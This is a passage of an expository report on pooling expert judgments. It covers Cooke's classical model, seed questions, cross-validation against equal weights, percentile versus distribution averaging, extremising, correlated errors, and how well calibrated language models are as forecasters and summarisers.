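Seed questions should also be independent of one another, which is harder to arrange. If five of the ten are about food prices in different countries and an unexpected drought raises all five prices, a well-calibrated expert can miss all five questions because of one event. Many experts can also miss the same question. In the data that Nane and Cooke print from a study of melting ice sheets, the true answer to one of the 16 seed questions was at or above the 95th percentile given by 18 of the 20 experts.

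Calleo found in simulations that when questions were related, the usual test rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, when it should have rejected 5%. In three real studies (on political violence, on terrorism and conflict, and on oil markets and growth), 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Some of the 390 experts who failed the test may therefore have been better calibrated than their scores indicate. Dependence between questions probably doesn't explain most of the failures, since it would have to be strong in many studies.

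### How well calibrated language models are

*QuantSightBench* (2026) is the closest match to the experts' task. It had models look up information and give 90% ranges for numerical forecasts. No model's ranges contained the true value 90% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, and companies have released several more since.

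Models are less well calibrated at more extreme probabilities. In *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025), several models estimated quantities that people can work out only roughly, and their 99% ranges contained the true value about 65% of the time.

The tests behind these figures differ too much to show whether models are as overconfident as human experts. An AI model whose 90% ranges contain the truth 79% of the time would miss about two out of ten seed questions, which usually isn't enough to fail the classical model's test, though most human experts do fail it. The same AI model would easily fail if it were tested on several hundred questions. P-values from different studies are comparable only if they are calculated for the same number of questions.

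In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) tested eight recent models on 287 yes-or-no questions, such as whether British economic growth would exceed a certain figure. They sorted the forecasts into ten groups by stated probability and calculated the expected calibration error, the average gap between the stated probability and how often the events happened, weighted by group size. The error was 0.058 (about 6 percentage points) for GPT-6 Astra and 0.110 (about 11 points) for Claude Opus 5.5, though the two were almost equally accurate.

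Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster could have an error of up to about 0.06 on 287 questions, because each group contains only about 29 events and chance creates gaps. GPT-6 Astra's result is therefore compatible with nearly perfect calibration on these questions, while Claude Opus 5.5's is harder to explain by chance. Good calibration did not make the forecasts very accurate, however. The best model's squared error was only about 31% lower than that of always answering 50%.

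### Seed questions for an AI system

An AI system that collects estimates from people can score them in the same way. A tool that asks a company's engineers when parts will fail could include ten questions about inspections due next month. It would have to ask for percentiles, because it can't reliably infer probabilities from how confidently an engineer writes. This won't work for most public consultations, because they ask largely about preferences and few respondents would answer ten extra questions.

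Language models need stricter seed questions than people do. A published answer may be in a model's training data, or the model may find it with a search, so questions whose answers already exist are a much weaker test. Wang and colleagues dealt with this by setting every question as of 1 July 2026, after the models' training data ended, and giving the models only material published before that date. Each new version of a model needs a new test.

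In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026), Zheng and Zhang weighted models separately for each subject, using 20% of two collections of exam questions as seed questions. They scored each model by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. This scoring rule is proper, and it produces much less extreme weights than Cooke's p-value. If two models' average scores differ by 0.5, the better one gets about 1.6 times the weight. The weighting helped mainly when the panel mixed strong and weak models. Public exam questions make doubtful seed questions, however, since the models may have trained on them.

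An analyst can also use seed questions to correct a model's ranges, which may be more useful than lowering its weight. If the model's 90% ranges contain the truth on only 79 of 100 seed questions, the analyst can find a rule that widens them enough to contain about 90, then apply that rule to its ranges for the real questions. Epstein and colleagues used a similar method to bring their models' 99% ranges up to 99% coverage. The classical model leaves experts' answers unchanged and adjusts only their weights. Correcting the ranges is reliable only if the real questions resemble the seed questions, so it could fail on the unusual questions for which people most want an estimate of the uncertainty.

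## Whether weighting by performance beats equal weights

To weight experts by performance, someone has to find ten or more good seed questions, and busy experts have to answer them. Equal weights require neither step, so the extra work is worthwhile only if it improves the answers to the questions that matter.

### Testing the weights on new questions

The obvious check is to score both pooled answers on the seed questions, and performance weights nearly always score higher. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that performance weights had the higher combined score in 32 of 33 studies, typically by a factor of 3.4. But the same questions were used to set the weights, so part of this advantage is luck.

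Performance weights look more accurate than they are when they are scored on the same questions used to set them. Suppose eight people with no skill each call ten coin tosses. The best of them will get at least seven right 78% of the time, so an analyst who gives that person all the weight and scores the panel on the same tosses will usually report an accuracy of 70% or more. On the next ten tosses, the panel's expected score is five. The classical model has the same problem, and it gets worse when the analyst also picks the cut-off that gives the best score on the seed questions.

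A proper test would use the answers to the real questions, but these rarely arrive in time. Cross-validation is a substitute that holds back some of the seed questions. With ten seed questions and the 80% split that Colson and Cooke recommend, it works like this:

1. Set aside two of the ten questions.
2. Calculate the experts' weights from the other eight.
3. Pool the experts' answers to the two questions, once with these weights and once with equal weights, and score both results.
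4. Repeat this for every possible pair, 45 in all, and average each method's scores.

Performance weights do better than equal weights if their average score is higher. The 80% split is a compromise between keeping the weights close to those the study actually used and leaving enough questions to test them. Two test questions give only a crude score, because a pooled answer can get just five different values for statistical accuracy, from about 0.007 to 0.94. Averaging over 45 pairs and comparing many studies makes up for some of this imprecision.

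### The dispute over leaving out one question

In his 2008 comment, Clemen tested the classical model on questions not used to set its weights. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights, and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in nine of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that favorable to performance weights would occur 21% of the time. Clemen compared equal weights to index funds, which stock-market gurus never seem able to beat.

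Cooke checked half of these results and confirmed them, but preferred a different test. He took 13 studies with at least 16 seed questions, set the weights using half the questions and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. Performance weights outperformed equal weights in 20 of the 26 comparisons.

*The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model* (Lin and Cheng, 2009) then applied the leave-one-out test to 40 studies. The classical model's score dropped considerably, and it no longer clearly beat equal weights. Both methods beat the best single expert. Lin and Cheng doubted whether seed questions were worth their cost.

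Cooke's main objection is that leaving out one question at a time is unfair to performance weights. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, explains this with a coin. One expert says it has an 80% chance of landing heads, and another says 20%. The analyst weights them by how well their probabilities fit the tosses so far, a simpler rule than the classical model's. After five heads and five tails, both experts fit equally well, so each gets half the weight and the combined probability of heads is 50%.

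If the analyst removes one of the tails, the remaining tosses give the first expert four times the second's weight, so the panel gives heads a 68% chance and the missing tail only 32%. Removing a head shifts the weights the other way, so the expert who was wrong about the removed toss always gains weight. If the panel predicts all ten tosses this way, it gives the actual results a combined probability almost 90 times lower than a constant 50% forecast would.

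The example depends on an exact tie, for which equal weights are ideal. Predicting a removed toss is no harder than predicting a new one when averaged over all the sequences a fair coin could produce. But this is only true of scores that the analyst calculates for each question and then adds up. Statistical accuracy is calculated from the counts for all the questions together, so small shifts against the weighted panel can accumulate. Cooke's objection to Clemen's test is therefore reasonable, though it doesn't show how much the bias affected the results. The 80% split avoids the problem because the analyst scores each pair of test questions separately, using a single set of weights, before averaging.

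Cooke also pointed out that the weights were unstable. In a nuclear safety study with 23 seed questions, one expert's weight ranged from 0.41 to 1 depending on which question was removed. He concluded that the leave-one-out test evaluates many different panels instead of the one the study used. But the instability is also a problem for performance weighting, because the analyst could easily have chosen only 22 of those questions.

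### Results from 49 studies

Colson and Cooke applied the 80% split to the same 33 studies, and performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 of them. Two equally good methods would produce such a lopsided result about one time in a thousand. But the performance-weighted score was typically only 1.4 times the equal-weighted one, compared with 3.4 times on the questions used to set the weights. Cooke and colleagues later extended the collection from 33 studies to 49, and performance weights scored higher in 42 of the 49.

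Performance weights raised informativeness but somewhat lowered statistical accuracy, the other part of the combined score. In the 49 studies, mean statistical accuracy was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. A perfectly calibrated panel would average about 0.5, so equal weights left little room to improve calibration.

In Cooke's 2013 simulations with five test questions, experts whose 90% ranges contained the truth only 80% of the time had a mean statistical accuracy of 0.41, and those whose ranges contained it 60% of the time had a mean of 0.23. Most of the 49 studies had only two or three test questions, so comparing them with the simulations is rough, but it suggests moderate overconfidence.

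Colson and Cooke found that performance weights doubled informativeness, which corresponds roughly to halving the width of a 90% range. In the combined score, this gain outweighs the loss of a fifth of the statistical accuracy, but a client may weigh the two differently. Someone planning a budget may have no use for a range twice as wide, while a dam operator who most fears a surprise may prefer it.

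The advantage of performance weighting is also smaller for a client who wants only a best estimate. According to Cooke and colleagues' figures, the equal-weighted panel's median was typically only about 13% further from the truth than the performance-weighted median on the questions used to set the weights.

Performance weights can also fail badly in a particular study. In one that Colson and Cooke call San Diego, performance weights scored 0.61 and equal weights 0.36 on the questions used to set the performance weights. In cross-validation, however, performance weights did less than half as well as equal weights. Neither the number of experts nor the number of seed questions predicted where performance weights would succeed. They did best where the panel's top expert was well calibrated. Colson and Cooke suggest that analysts run cross-validation on their own study and consider equal weights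 if performance weights fail it.

The weights can be unstable even where the method works on average. A 2018 study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions, which gives 560 ways to choose 13 questions for setting the weights. Eight of the experts received some weight in at least one of these cases. For seven of them, the weight ranged from 0 to 1, so the same person could supply the panel's entire answer or none of it, depending on which three questions were left out. Cooke and colleagues accept that cross-validation supports the method but not any particular set of weights.

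### What the random expert test adds

Cross-validation divides a small number of questions into even smaller sets. The shuffling test by Cooke and colleagues avoids this by using all the seed questions to compare the experts directly. They shuffled each panel 1,000 times to test what they call the random expert hypothesis, that the experts on a panel are interchangeable.

Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions. The first is well calibrated: one, four, four and one of the true answers fall in her four intervals, for a statistical accuracy of 0.83. For the second, all the true answers fall in the two outer intervals, five in each, and he scores almost zero. The panel's average is about 0.42. If the analyst shuffles the answers between them, each shuffled expert will have counts of roughly three, two, two and three, and score about 0.002. A real panel whose average is far above that of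 its shuffled versions therefore contains experts who differ consistently across the questions.

In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average statistical accuracy was higher than in at least 95% of the shuffled versions. If the experts were interchangeable, this should have happened in only two or three studies.

Shuffling leaves the equal-weighted answer unchanged, because each question keeps the same set of answers. Cooke and colleagues argue that anyone who considers equal weights at least as good as performance weights must therefore believe that experts are interchangeable, and that the test refutes this belief. But someone can hold that view of equal weights and still believe that experts differ in skill, because the seed questions may be too few to identify the better ones.

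In Cooke's simulations, an expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time outscores a perfectly calibrated one on about 14% of ten-question tests and 24% of five-question tests. Analysts therefore need cross-validation to show whether they can use the differences that the random expert test detects. Cooke and colleagues also estimate that the random expert hypothesis may be true in about a fifth of the studies, where performance weights would reflect only luck.

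### Evidence from outside Cooke's group

Cooke co-wrote both of the large cross-validation papers on his own method, and the papers use studies whose analysts had already chosen that method. He and his colleagues have published the data, so others can check the results, but the independent checks by Clemen and by Lin and Cheng were less favourable. Colson and Cooke reply that some of Lin and Cheng's scores differ greatly from those in the original studies, even before any questions are removed. Another team wrote the code that Colson and Cooke used, and errors in it were found only after it was first published.

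In *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020) compared equal and performance weights using 58 people's answers to 13 questions in the IDEA exercise on the Great Barrier Reef. The median group's combined score was 0.41 with equal weights, and 0.50 or 0.60 with the two versions of performance weights that used an optimised cut-off. The improvement came from narrower ranges, as statistical accuracy was about the same. In some groups, the optimised weights gave best estimates that were less accurate than the median individual's.

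These gains are modest, especially since Hemming and colleagues tested the weights on the same questions they had used to set them. They conclude that nobody can be sure in advance that performance weights will help. They also had trouble finding questions that would resolve within three to six months, even though scientists monitor the reef closely. In a field with less monitoring, the seed questions might have to be so far from the real subject that the weights would mean little.

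### Why simple averages are hard to beat

Economists have compared weighted and simple averages for much longer. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) reviewed more than 200 works and noted that the simple average performed best or almost best in many studies. Stock and Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004, according to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015). It is a puzzle because giving more weight to better forecasters should improve the combined forecast.

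The usual explanation is estimation error: the analyst has to estimate the weights from a limited record, and wrong weights can do more harm than the right ones would do good. For example, suppose two forecasters make independent errors that average out to zero. The better forecaster's average squared error is 4 and the other's is 6. If the better one gets weight w, then

average squared error of the combination = w² × 4 + (1 − w)² × 6

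| Weight on the better forecaster | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 50% (simple average) | 2.50 |
| 60% (ideal) | 2.40 |
| 70% | 2.50 |
| 80% | 2.80 |
| 90% | 3.30 |

The ideal weights reduce the error by only 4%, and any weight outside the range of 50% to 70% does worse than the simple average. If the analyst estimates each forecaster's squared error from ten past forecasts, and the errors are normally distributed, the weight will fall in that range slightly less than half the time.

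*Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts* (Elliott, 2011) shows the same problem in real forecasts of American economic output. Elliott formed 9,015 groups of three forecasters from a long-running survey, calculated the best weights from the first two-thirds of each group's record, and tested them on the rest. The weights necessarily beat the simple average on the data used to calculate them, but on the later data the simple average was more accurate for more than half of the groups.

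There was also little to gain from weighting these forecasters. Their errors were similar in size, and nearly all pairs of forecasters tended to be wrong in the same direction because the same economic shocks surprised them. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) adds that two sets of weights have to be surprisingly different before the resulting forecasts differ meaningfully.

Experts on the panels in the classical model's studies differ in performance far more than this group of economists, so there is more to gain from weighting them differently. The two fields also measure success differently. Economists usually score a single number, and averaging forecasts brings it closer to the truth by cancelling some of the errors. The classical model scores a whole distribution, and averaging the distributions of experts who disagree produces a wide one. Much of the benefit of performance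 weights in those studies comes from removing this extra width. Performance weights can therefore improve a panel's ranges while a simple average remains hard to beat for its best estimate.

Elliott mentions methods by Diebold and Pauly that move the estimated weights part of the way towards equal weights. In the example with two forecasters, an analyst who wrongly estimates a weight of 80% and moves it halfway to 50% ends up at 65%, which beats the simple average.

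### Weighting a panel of language models

Seed questions take much less time to answer when the panellists are language models, since a model can answer hundreds in minutes. Zheng and Zhang tested their version of performance weights on questions they had not used to set the weights. With three strong models, every pooling method was about 94% accurate on the easier of two collections of exam questions. On the harder one, accuracy was 88.0% with performance weights and 86.0% with equal weights.

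The best single model was 88.0% accurate on the harder questions. Combining it with four other models, some of them much weaker, reduced accuracy to 83.8% with equal weights and 87.8% with performance weights. Performance weights therefore mostly kept the weaker models from lowering the panel's accuracy, but did not make it better than its best member.

Estimation error also affected these results. With five seed questions per subject, giving each model one overall weight scored 86.5%, compared with 85.9% for giving it a separate weight for each subject. With 50 per subject, the separate weights did better, by 87.4% to 86.8%. An organisation with only a few seed questions should therefore estimate one weight per model and keep the weights fairly close to equal.

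Weighting helped most when some panellists were badly wrong. Zheng and Zhang combined three real models with five artificial ones that were generally reliable but confidently wrong about economics. On economics questions, the equal-weighted panel got 67.4% right and the performance-weighted panel 88.9%. Without seed questions, the organisation would have no reliable way to tell which models to trust. Equal weights are then the sensible default, but the organisation should choose the members carefully, because a poor model's answers will count as much as a good one's.

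### When an AI system weights sources without being told to

A language model that reads several people's estimates and writes a conclusion gives some estimates more influence than others, even if nobody has set weights. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) measured this with six models. Each model read a workplace chat in which four sources gave conflicting figures, such as the share of customers a company would keep, and then gave its own estimate. Pradhan and Goley varied how one source, often an analyst, presented its figure. They also varied which way each source leaned, so they could calculate each source's share of the total influence on the model's estimate, which would be 25% if all four had equal influence.

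| How the source presented its figure | Customer retention | Advertising returns | Disease prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare claim | 17–29% | 33–45% | 29–44% |
| Sound method, valid statistics | 44–72% | 56–92% | 62–90% |
| Sound method, impossible statistics | 40–60% | 58–92% | 65–95% |

The ranges run from the least to the most affected model. Giving more weight to a source that explains its method is reasonable, but the models should have recognized from the impossible statistics that something was wrong. In one case, the analyst claimed a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03% from 2,400 customers. A correct interval would have been more than 50 times as wide.

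When Pradhan and Goley showed the models the retention claim by itself and asked for a statistical review, the models identified the flaw at least 95% of the time. When the claim was one of four in a chat, the five models whose reasoning was visible questioned it in only 12% to 29% of cases, and often relied on the source anyway.

Telling the models to check the statistics helped only partly. Given a checklist of the exact flaws to look for, Claude Sonnet 4.5 relied much less on the source with impossible statistics, but also less on the one with valid statistics. Some other models relied more on both. The newer models that have since replaced several of these may do better. Still, a summariser with this weakness would give extra influence to whoever writes most like a statistician, which is easy to do with another language model's help.

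A source's name can have a similar effect. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports that language models prefer particular sources, that these preferences sometimes completely override the content, and that simple instructions often fail to remove them. This amounts to weighting sources by prestige, which is a poor guide to performance even among human experts.

It is safest to have the model only extract each person's estimate and reasons, and to have ordinary software pool the estimates using weights that the analyst has chosen and recorded. The analyst should choose performance weights if there are enough good seed questions and the weights pass cross-validation, and equal weights otherwise.

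This is harder when the output is a written summary, because there are no numbers to pool. An organisation can at least test for hidden weights. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) uses equally plausible conflicting facts, so any consistent preference must come from the source. Similarly, an organisation could swap the names on two submissions, or rewrite a plain one in technical language without changing its content, and run the summariser again. If the conclusion changes more than it does between identical runs, the system is giving weight to the name or the style.

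## Pooling rules and the problem of shared errors

Weights determine how much each panellist counts, but the analyst still has to decide what to average. The same panel with the same weights can give very different results depending on whether the analyst pools best guesses, percentiles or whole distributions.

### Four rules and two experts who disagree

Cooke and colleagues use an example with two experts, one whose 90% range is 0 to 1 and one whose range is 10 to 11. If their medians are 0.5 and 10.5, the common pooling rules give these results:

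| Rule | Pooled answer |
|---|---|
| Mean of the best guesses | 5.5 |
| Median of the best guesses | 5.5 (with only two experts, the same as the mean) |
| Averaging percentiles | 90% range of 5 to 6 |
| Averaging distributions | 90% range of roughly 0 to 11 |

Suppose one expert's 5th and 95th percentiles are 0 and 1, and another's are 10 and 11. Averaging the percentiles gives a narrow range of 5 to 6, but both experts would be astonished if the true value fell there.

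To average distributions, the analyst picks a value and averages the probabilities the experts assign to the truth being below it. If one expert is almost certain that the truth is below 5 and another is almost certain that it isn't, the pooled probability that it is below 5 is about 50%. Repeating this for every value gives a distribution with half its probability near each expert's range, which keeps the disagreement visible.

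Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, shows that the difference is general. For averaged distributions with equal weights,

pooled variance = average of the experts' variances + variance of the experts' means

The second term grows as the experts' estimates move apart. Averaging percentiles has no such term, and the variance of the pooled distribution is never larger than the average of the experts' variances. If the second expert had said 1,000 to 1,001, the pooled range would still be one unit wide.

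Percentile averaging is popular partly because it is easy. Three percentiles don't describe a whole distribution, so to average distributions, an analyst must first assume something about the gaps, for example that probability is spread evenly between adjacent percentiles. Averaging percentiles requires only a spreadsheet, and Cooke and colleagues say that people usually do it without realising that they have chosen a rule.

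### The case for averaging percentiles, and Cooke's reply

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler defended averaging percentiles (a type of quantile) in their 2013 paper *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* Averaging percentiles gives a pooled distribution with the same mean as averaging the experts' distributions, but always a narrower one. This helps if the experts are well calibrated, because averaging their distributions would then make the pooled range too wide. They tested both rules on economists' forecasts of American growth and inflation, and averaging percentiles did better, even where the averaged distributions were already overconfident.

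Results from studies using the classical model suggest the opposite. Colson and Cooke report that averaged percentiles failed the test of statistical accuracy at the 5% level in 18 of 33 studies. In Cooke's larger set of 49, they failed in 28, and in 15 of those a well-calibrated panel would produce so large a mismatch less than once in a thousand times. Averaged distributions with equal weights failed in only two, about as many as perfect calibration would give. The averaged percentiles were about twice as informative, but their narrower ranges are of little use if the true values often fall outside them.

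Differences between the two sets of forecasters probably explain much of the conflict. Economists predicting next year's growth work from the same published figures, so their ranges tend to overlap and the choice of pooling rule matters less. Most experts in the classical model's studies give ranges that are too narrow, and these ranges often don't overlap. In that case, averaging percentiles discards the gap between experts' ranges, which is some of the best evidence of how uncertain the answer is.

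An analyst can plot the experts' ranges before choosing a rule, but the plot won't always show whether averaging percentiles will fail. Cooke compares two studies in which some experts' ranges didn't overlap. Averaged percentiles had a statistical accuracy of 0.45 in one and about 0.0000000002 in the other, a study of oil. The results differed because of where the true answers fell, which nobody knows in advance. Averaging distributions is therefore safer when ranges don't overlap.

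The best rule may differ even within a single forecast. Yu, Taylor and Meng found in *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining* that, for forecasts of Covid deaths, one rule could be better for the middle of the distribution and the other for the extremes. Cooke also accepts percentile averaging for a different task, interpolating between two distributions. If an expert has described how widely a pollutant spreads at 10 and at 20 kilometres downwind, averaging the percentiles gives a reasonable distribution for 15 kilometres, whereas averaging the distributions can give a wider distribution than the one for 20 kilometres.

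### Averaging best guesses

Many panels give only best guesses, and the analyst takes their mean, which can be far from the truth. In a panel at the CDC, the American public health agency, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The average of their medians was 533, and the true number was 200. Cooke and colleagues instead pooled the experts' distributions and took the median of the result, which was close to 200 with either equal or performance weights.

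Across the 49 studies, averaging the experts' medians also produced larger errors than taking the median of their equally weighted combined distribution. The average error was 1,472 times the true value for the first method, because of a few enormous errors, and 3.8 times for the second. The geometric mean of the errors, which these outliers affect much less, was 63% of the true value for the first method and 43% for the second.

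Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, looked at 40 panels with at least ten experts each and found that averaging their medians was only marginally more accurate than picking one expert at random. Averaging reduces error only when some people guess too high and others too low. If nine experts correctly say 100 and the tenth says 1,000,000, no low guess offsets the high one, and the mean misses by 99,990. An expert picked at random is exactly right nine times out of ten and misses by 999,900 the tenth time, so the average miss is also 99,990.

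Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, concludes that analysts should not pool experts' point estimates, and that adding experts makes the pooled estimate worse. The evidence is strong for the mean but weaker for the median, because the median in the example is exactly 100 and the comparison in the 49 studies was with the average of the medians, not the median of the medians. An organisation that already has point estimates should take their median, but one that is still designing its questions should ask for ranges too.

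*Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* proposes combining experts' probability distributions by taking the median of their probabilities at each value instead of the mean. It shows that the median is better calibrated than the mean when the experts are well calibrated and independent, though few panels meet both conditions.

### Extremising

For a yes-or-no question, each panellist gives one probability, and the average tends to be too close to one half. Forecasters often correct for this by extremising, which pushes the average towards 0 or 1:

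extremised probability = pᵃ ÷ (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

Here p is the average probability and a is an exponent, usually above 1. If p is 0.70 and a is 2, the result is 0.49 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84. The formula raises the odds to the power a, so 7 to 3 becomes 49 to 9.

A pooled forecast can rightly be more confident than the average panellist. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) explains why. In a simple example, a basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one, and two forecasters estimate the probability that it is the two-headed coin. Each sees one flip of the coin land heads and correctly says 2/3. The right pooled answer is 4/5 if they saw separate flips, because the coin has then landed heads twice, but it is still 2/3 if they both saw the same flip.

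Squaring the odds turns 2/3 into 4/5, which is correct if the two forecasters saw separate flips but wrong if they saw the same one. The forecasts are identical in both cases, so the analyst can't choose the exponent from them alone. The gap between the two correct probabilities grows with the size of the panel. With ten forecasters, the correct probability is 99.9% if each saw a separate flip land heads, but 67% if they all watched the same flip.

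*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* adds a reason unrelated to evidence. A forecaster who should say 98% can err upwards by at most two points but downwards by much more, so random mistakes pull the average towards one half. The median doesn't have this problem.

The best-known practical support for extremising comes from the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence. Satopää and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Mellers and others from the project, which found that extremising can improve pooled forecasts of international events. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues credit the project's success to five things: finding talented forecasters, training them, putting them in teams, grouping the best into elite teams, and developing new algorithms for combining forecasts. Because the algorithms were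 only one of these, the project's success is not a clean test of extremising.

How far to extremise depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. According to *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015), the average of a team that works closely together needs little extremising, while forecasts from very different sources need a lot. By the same logic, an analyst should extremise the last round of a Delphi study less than the first, because the panellists have read one another's rationales by then. If ten forecasters all say 70% after reading the same report, they have supplied only one report's worth of evidence, which doesn't justify raising their answer to 84%.

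The formula has another weakness, which matters for rare events. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) describes the correction as a push away from the prior, the probability before anyone saw evidence. The usual formula instead pushes away from one half. Suppose a type of dam has a 5% chance of developing a serious leak within ten years, and two engineers with separate evidence about one such dam each say 20%. Both have found reasons to worry, and combining their evidence properly gives about 54%, whereas squaring the odds gives 6%.

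Analysts also have to choose the exponent, which *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* criticizes as an extra number to adjust. An exponent that worked on last year's questions may not suit new questions or a new panel. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) examines when it is right to do the opposite and move the combined forecast towards one half. An obvious candidate is a panel of overconfident forecasters who share most of their evidence.

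More elaborate formulas may not help much. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, found that most of the methods they compared beat the simple average and the median, but that most also performed very similarly to one another. An analyst's time is probably better spent finding out where the panellists got their evidence.

### What 1,000 opinions are worth

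Shared evidence also limits how much an estimate improves as the panel grows. Suppose n people estimate a quantity. Their errors average out to zero in the long run and have the same variance, σ², and any two people's errors have a correlation of r. The variance of a sum is the total of all the individual variances, n of them, plus a covariance of rσ² for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean:

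variance of the mean = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

The mean of m independent estimates would have a variance of σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal shows how many independent judgments the panel is worth:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Correlation | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
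| 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

If people's errors have a correlation of 0.1, which most people would call weak, 1,000 opinions are worth about ten independent ones. The effective number can't exceed 1 ÷ r, where r is the correlation, so going from 100 people to 1,000 adds less than one independent judgment.

An analyst can't detect this from the answers alone, because a shared error doesn't widen their spread. If the analyst treated those 1,000 answers as independent and calculated a margin of error from their spread, it would be more than ten times too small.

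### How strongly experts' errors are correlated

Wilson (2017), in *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts*, measured correlations between experts' errors in 45 of the classical model's earlier studies. Wilson and Farrow, in *Combining Judgements from Correlated Experts*, report that at least one pair of experts had a correlation above 0.67 in 93% of the studies, and above 0.95 in 73%. Strong negative correlations, which would help the mean, were much rarer, and only 16% of the studies had a pair below −0.67.

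These figures describe the most similar pair in each study, so they overstate how alike a typical pair is. A panel of ten has 45 pairs, and with only ten questions, one pair could easily reach 0.67 by chance. Chance is a poor explanation for 0.95, but a single question that both experts missed by a huge margin can produce a correlation that high.

Cooke's analysis of 40 panels gives a better estimate of the average correlation between experts, 0.39. He measured it by where each true answer fell within each expert's distribution, which puts questions in different units on the same scale. If the errors in experts' best guesses are about as closely related, a panel of ten provides roughly as much information as two independent experts. Whether one expert's 90% range contained the true answer was much less closely related to whether a colleague's did. This may partly explain why larger panels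 in Cooke's data had better statistical accuracy but did not have more accurate averaged best guesses.

Experts' errors can be correlated even if the experts never meet. Contact can increase the correlation through herding, but people who trained in the same departments and read the same journals share errors before the first round begins. Wilson and Farrow cite an experiment with the IDEA protocol in which the correlation between experts changed little after they had discussed the questions. They also point out a drawback of Delphi's anonymity. Panellists who can't see who gave which answer can't tell that four of the nine come from the same laboratory, so they can't give less weight to those four agreeing.

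An analyst can try to estimate the correlations and allow for them. Methods that did this gave better forecasts in Wilson's studies with correlated experts. Wilson and Farrow report that, where at least one pair of experts was highly correlated, one of the two methods that model correlation gave the best predictions in 60% to 88% of studies, depending on the measure of error. But these tests used the same questions to estimate the correlations and to score the forecasts, which favours the more complicated methods. Ten seed questions are also very little data for estimating 45 correlations. Choosing panellists with different training, employers and data is easier, and it reduces the shared errors themselves.

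### Copied comments and machine-written responses

An AI system that summarizes a public consultation receives far more responses than any expert panel gives, and usually has less information about where they came from. Suppose a council asks how many days a year a road floods, and 1,000 people reply. Of these, 100 have each kept their own count, and the other 900 repeat the figure in a campaign's template letter. Suppose also the campaign's figure is about as reliable as one resident's count.

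In a plain average, the campaign's figure has 90% of the weight. The variance of the result is 0.9² + 0.1² ÷ 100, or about 0.81 times that of a single count, so the 1,000 replies are worth about 1.2 independent ones. Treating the letter as one reply would give the council 101 independent replies. The copies therefore make the estimate worse, because they take weight away from the people who had something to report. The median worked well against a few wild guesses, but it fails here because it returns the campaign's figure.

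The same arithmetic applies to people who all read the same newspaper article and describe it in their own words. Software that looks for matching text would detect the letters but miss these descriptions.

Copies matter less if the council wants to know what people prefer. If 900 real residents sign the same letter asking for the road to be raised, 900 residents want it raised. But in the 2023 vaping consultation that Black describes, most of the respondents apparently weren't real, and counting the fraudulent responses would have cut support for restrictions on disposable vapes from about 80% to roughly 20%.

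Language models make such campaigns harder to spot because they can word the same argument differently for every sender. This also makes it hard to tell how many of the responses governments received in 2025 and 2026 were machine-written. Even a reliable test for machine-written text would only partly solve the problem. A resident who has counted the floods still supplies independent evidence if a chatbot tidies up the letter, and a letter written by hand may only copy the campaign's figure. For a factual question, the analyst needs to know where the figure came from.

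A prose summary hides all of this. "Many respondents reported frequent flooding" could be based on 900 copies of the same letter or on 20 people's descriptions of their own flooded cellars, and no reader could recalculate it because the model followed no stated pooling rule. A department could use ordinary software to group near-identical responses first, then publish the number of responses and the number of distinct texts. For factual claims that affect the decision, officials should trace the figures to their sources and pool one estimate from each source.

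The same limit applies to panels of language models. Runs of one model are likely to share many errors, so even thousands of runs provide no more information than 1 ÷ r independent judgments, where r is the average correlation between the runs' errors.

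## AI systems that summarise many people's opinions

An opinion summariser pools free text instead of numbers. It has to interpret each response and identify which ones make the same point before it can count anything, and mistakes at that stage carry through to the final summary.

### From one response to a line in a report

Most government tools follow the same stages as the transport department's. They find themes, label each response with the themes that apply, and count the responses under each theme. A person or a language model then writes the summary. DSIT's *Consult*, the British technology ministry's public record for its Consult tool, gives the example of a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, for which the tool might list the themes "freedom of choice", "descriptive food labelling" and "making healthy food cheaper".

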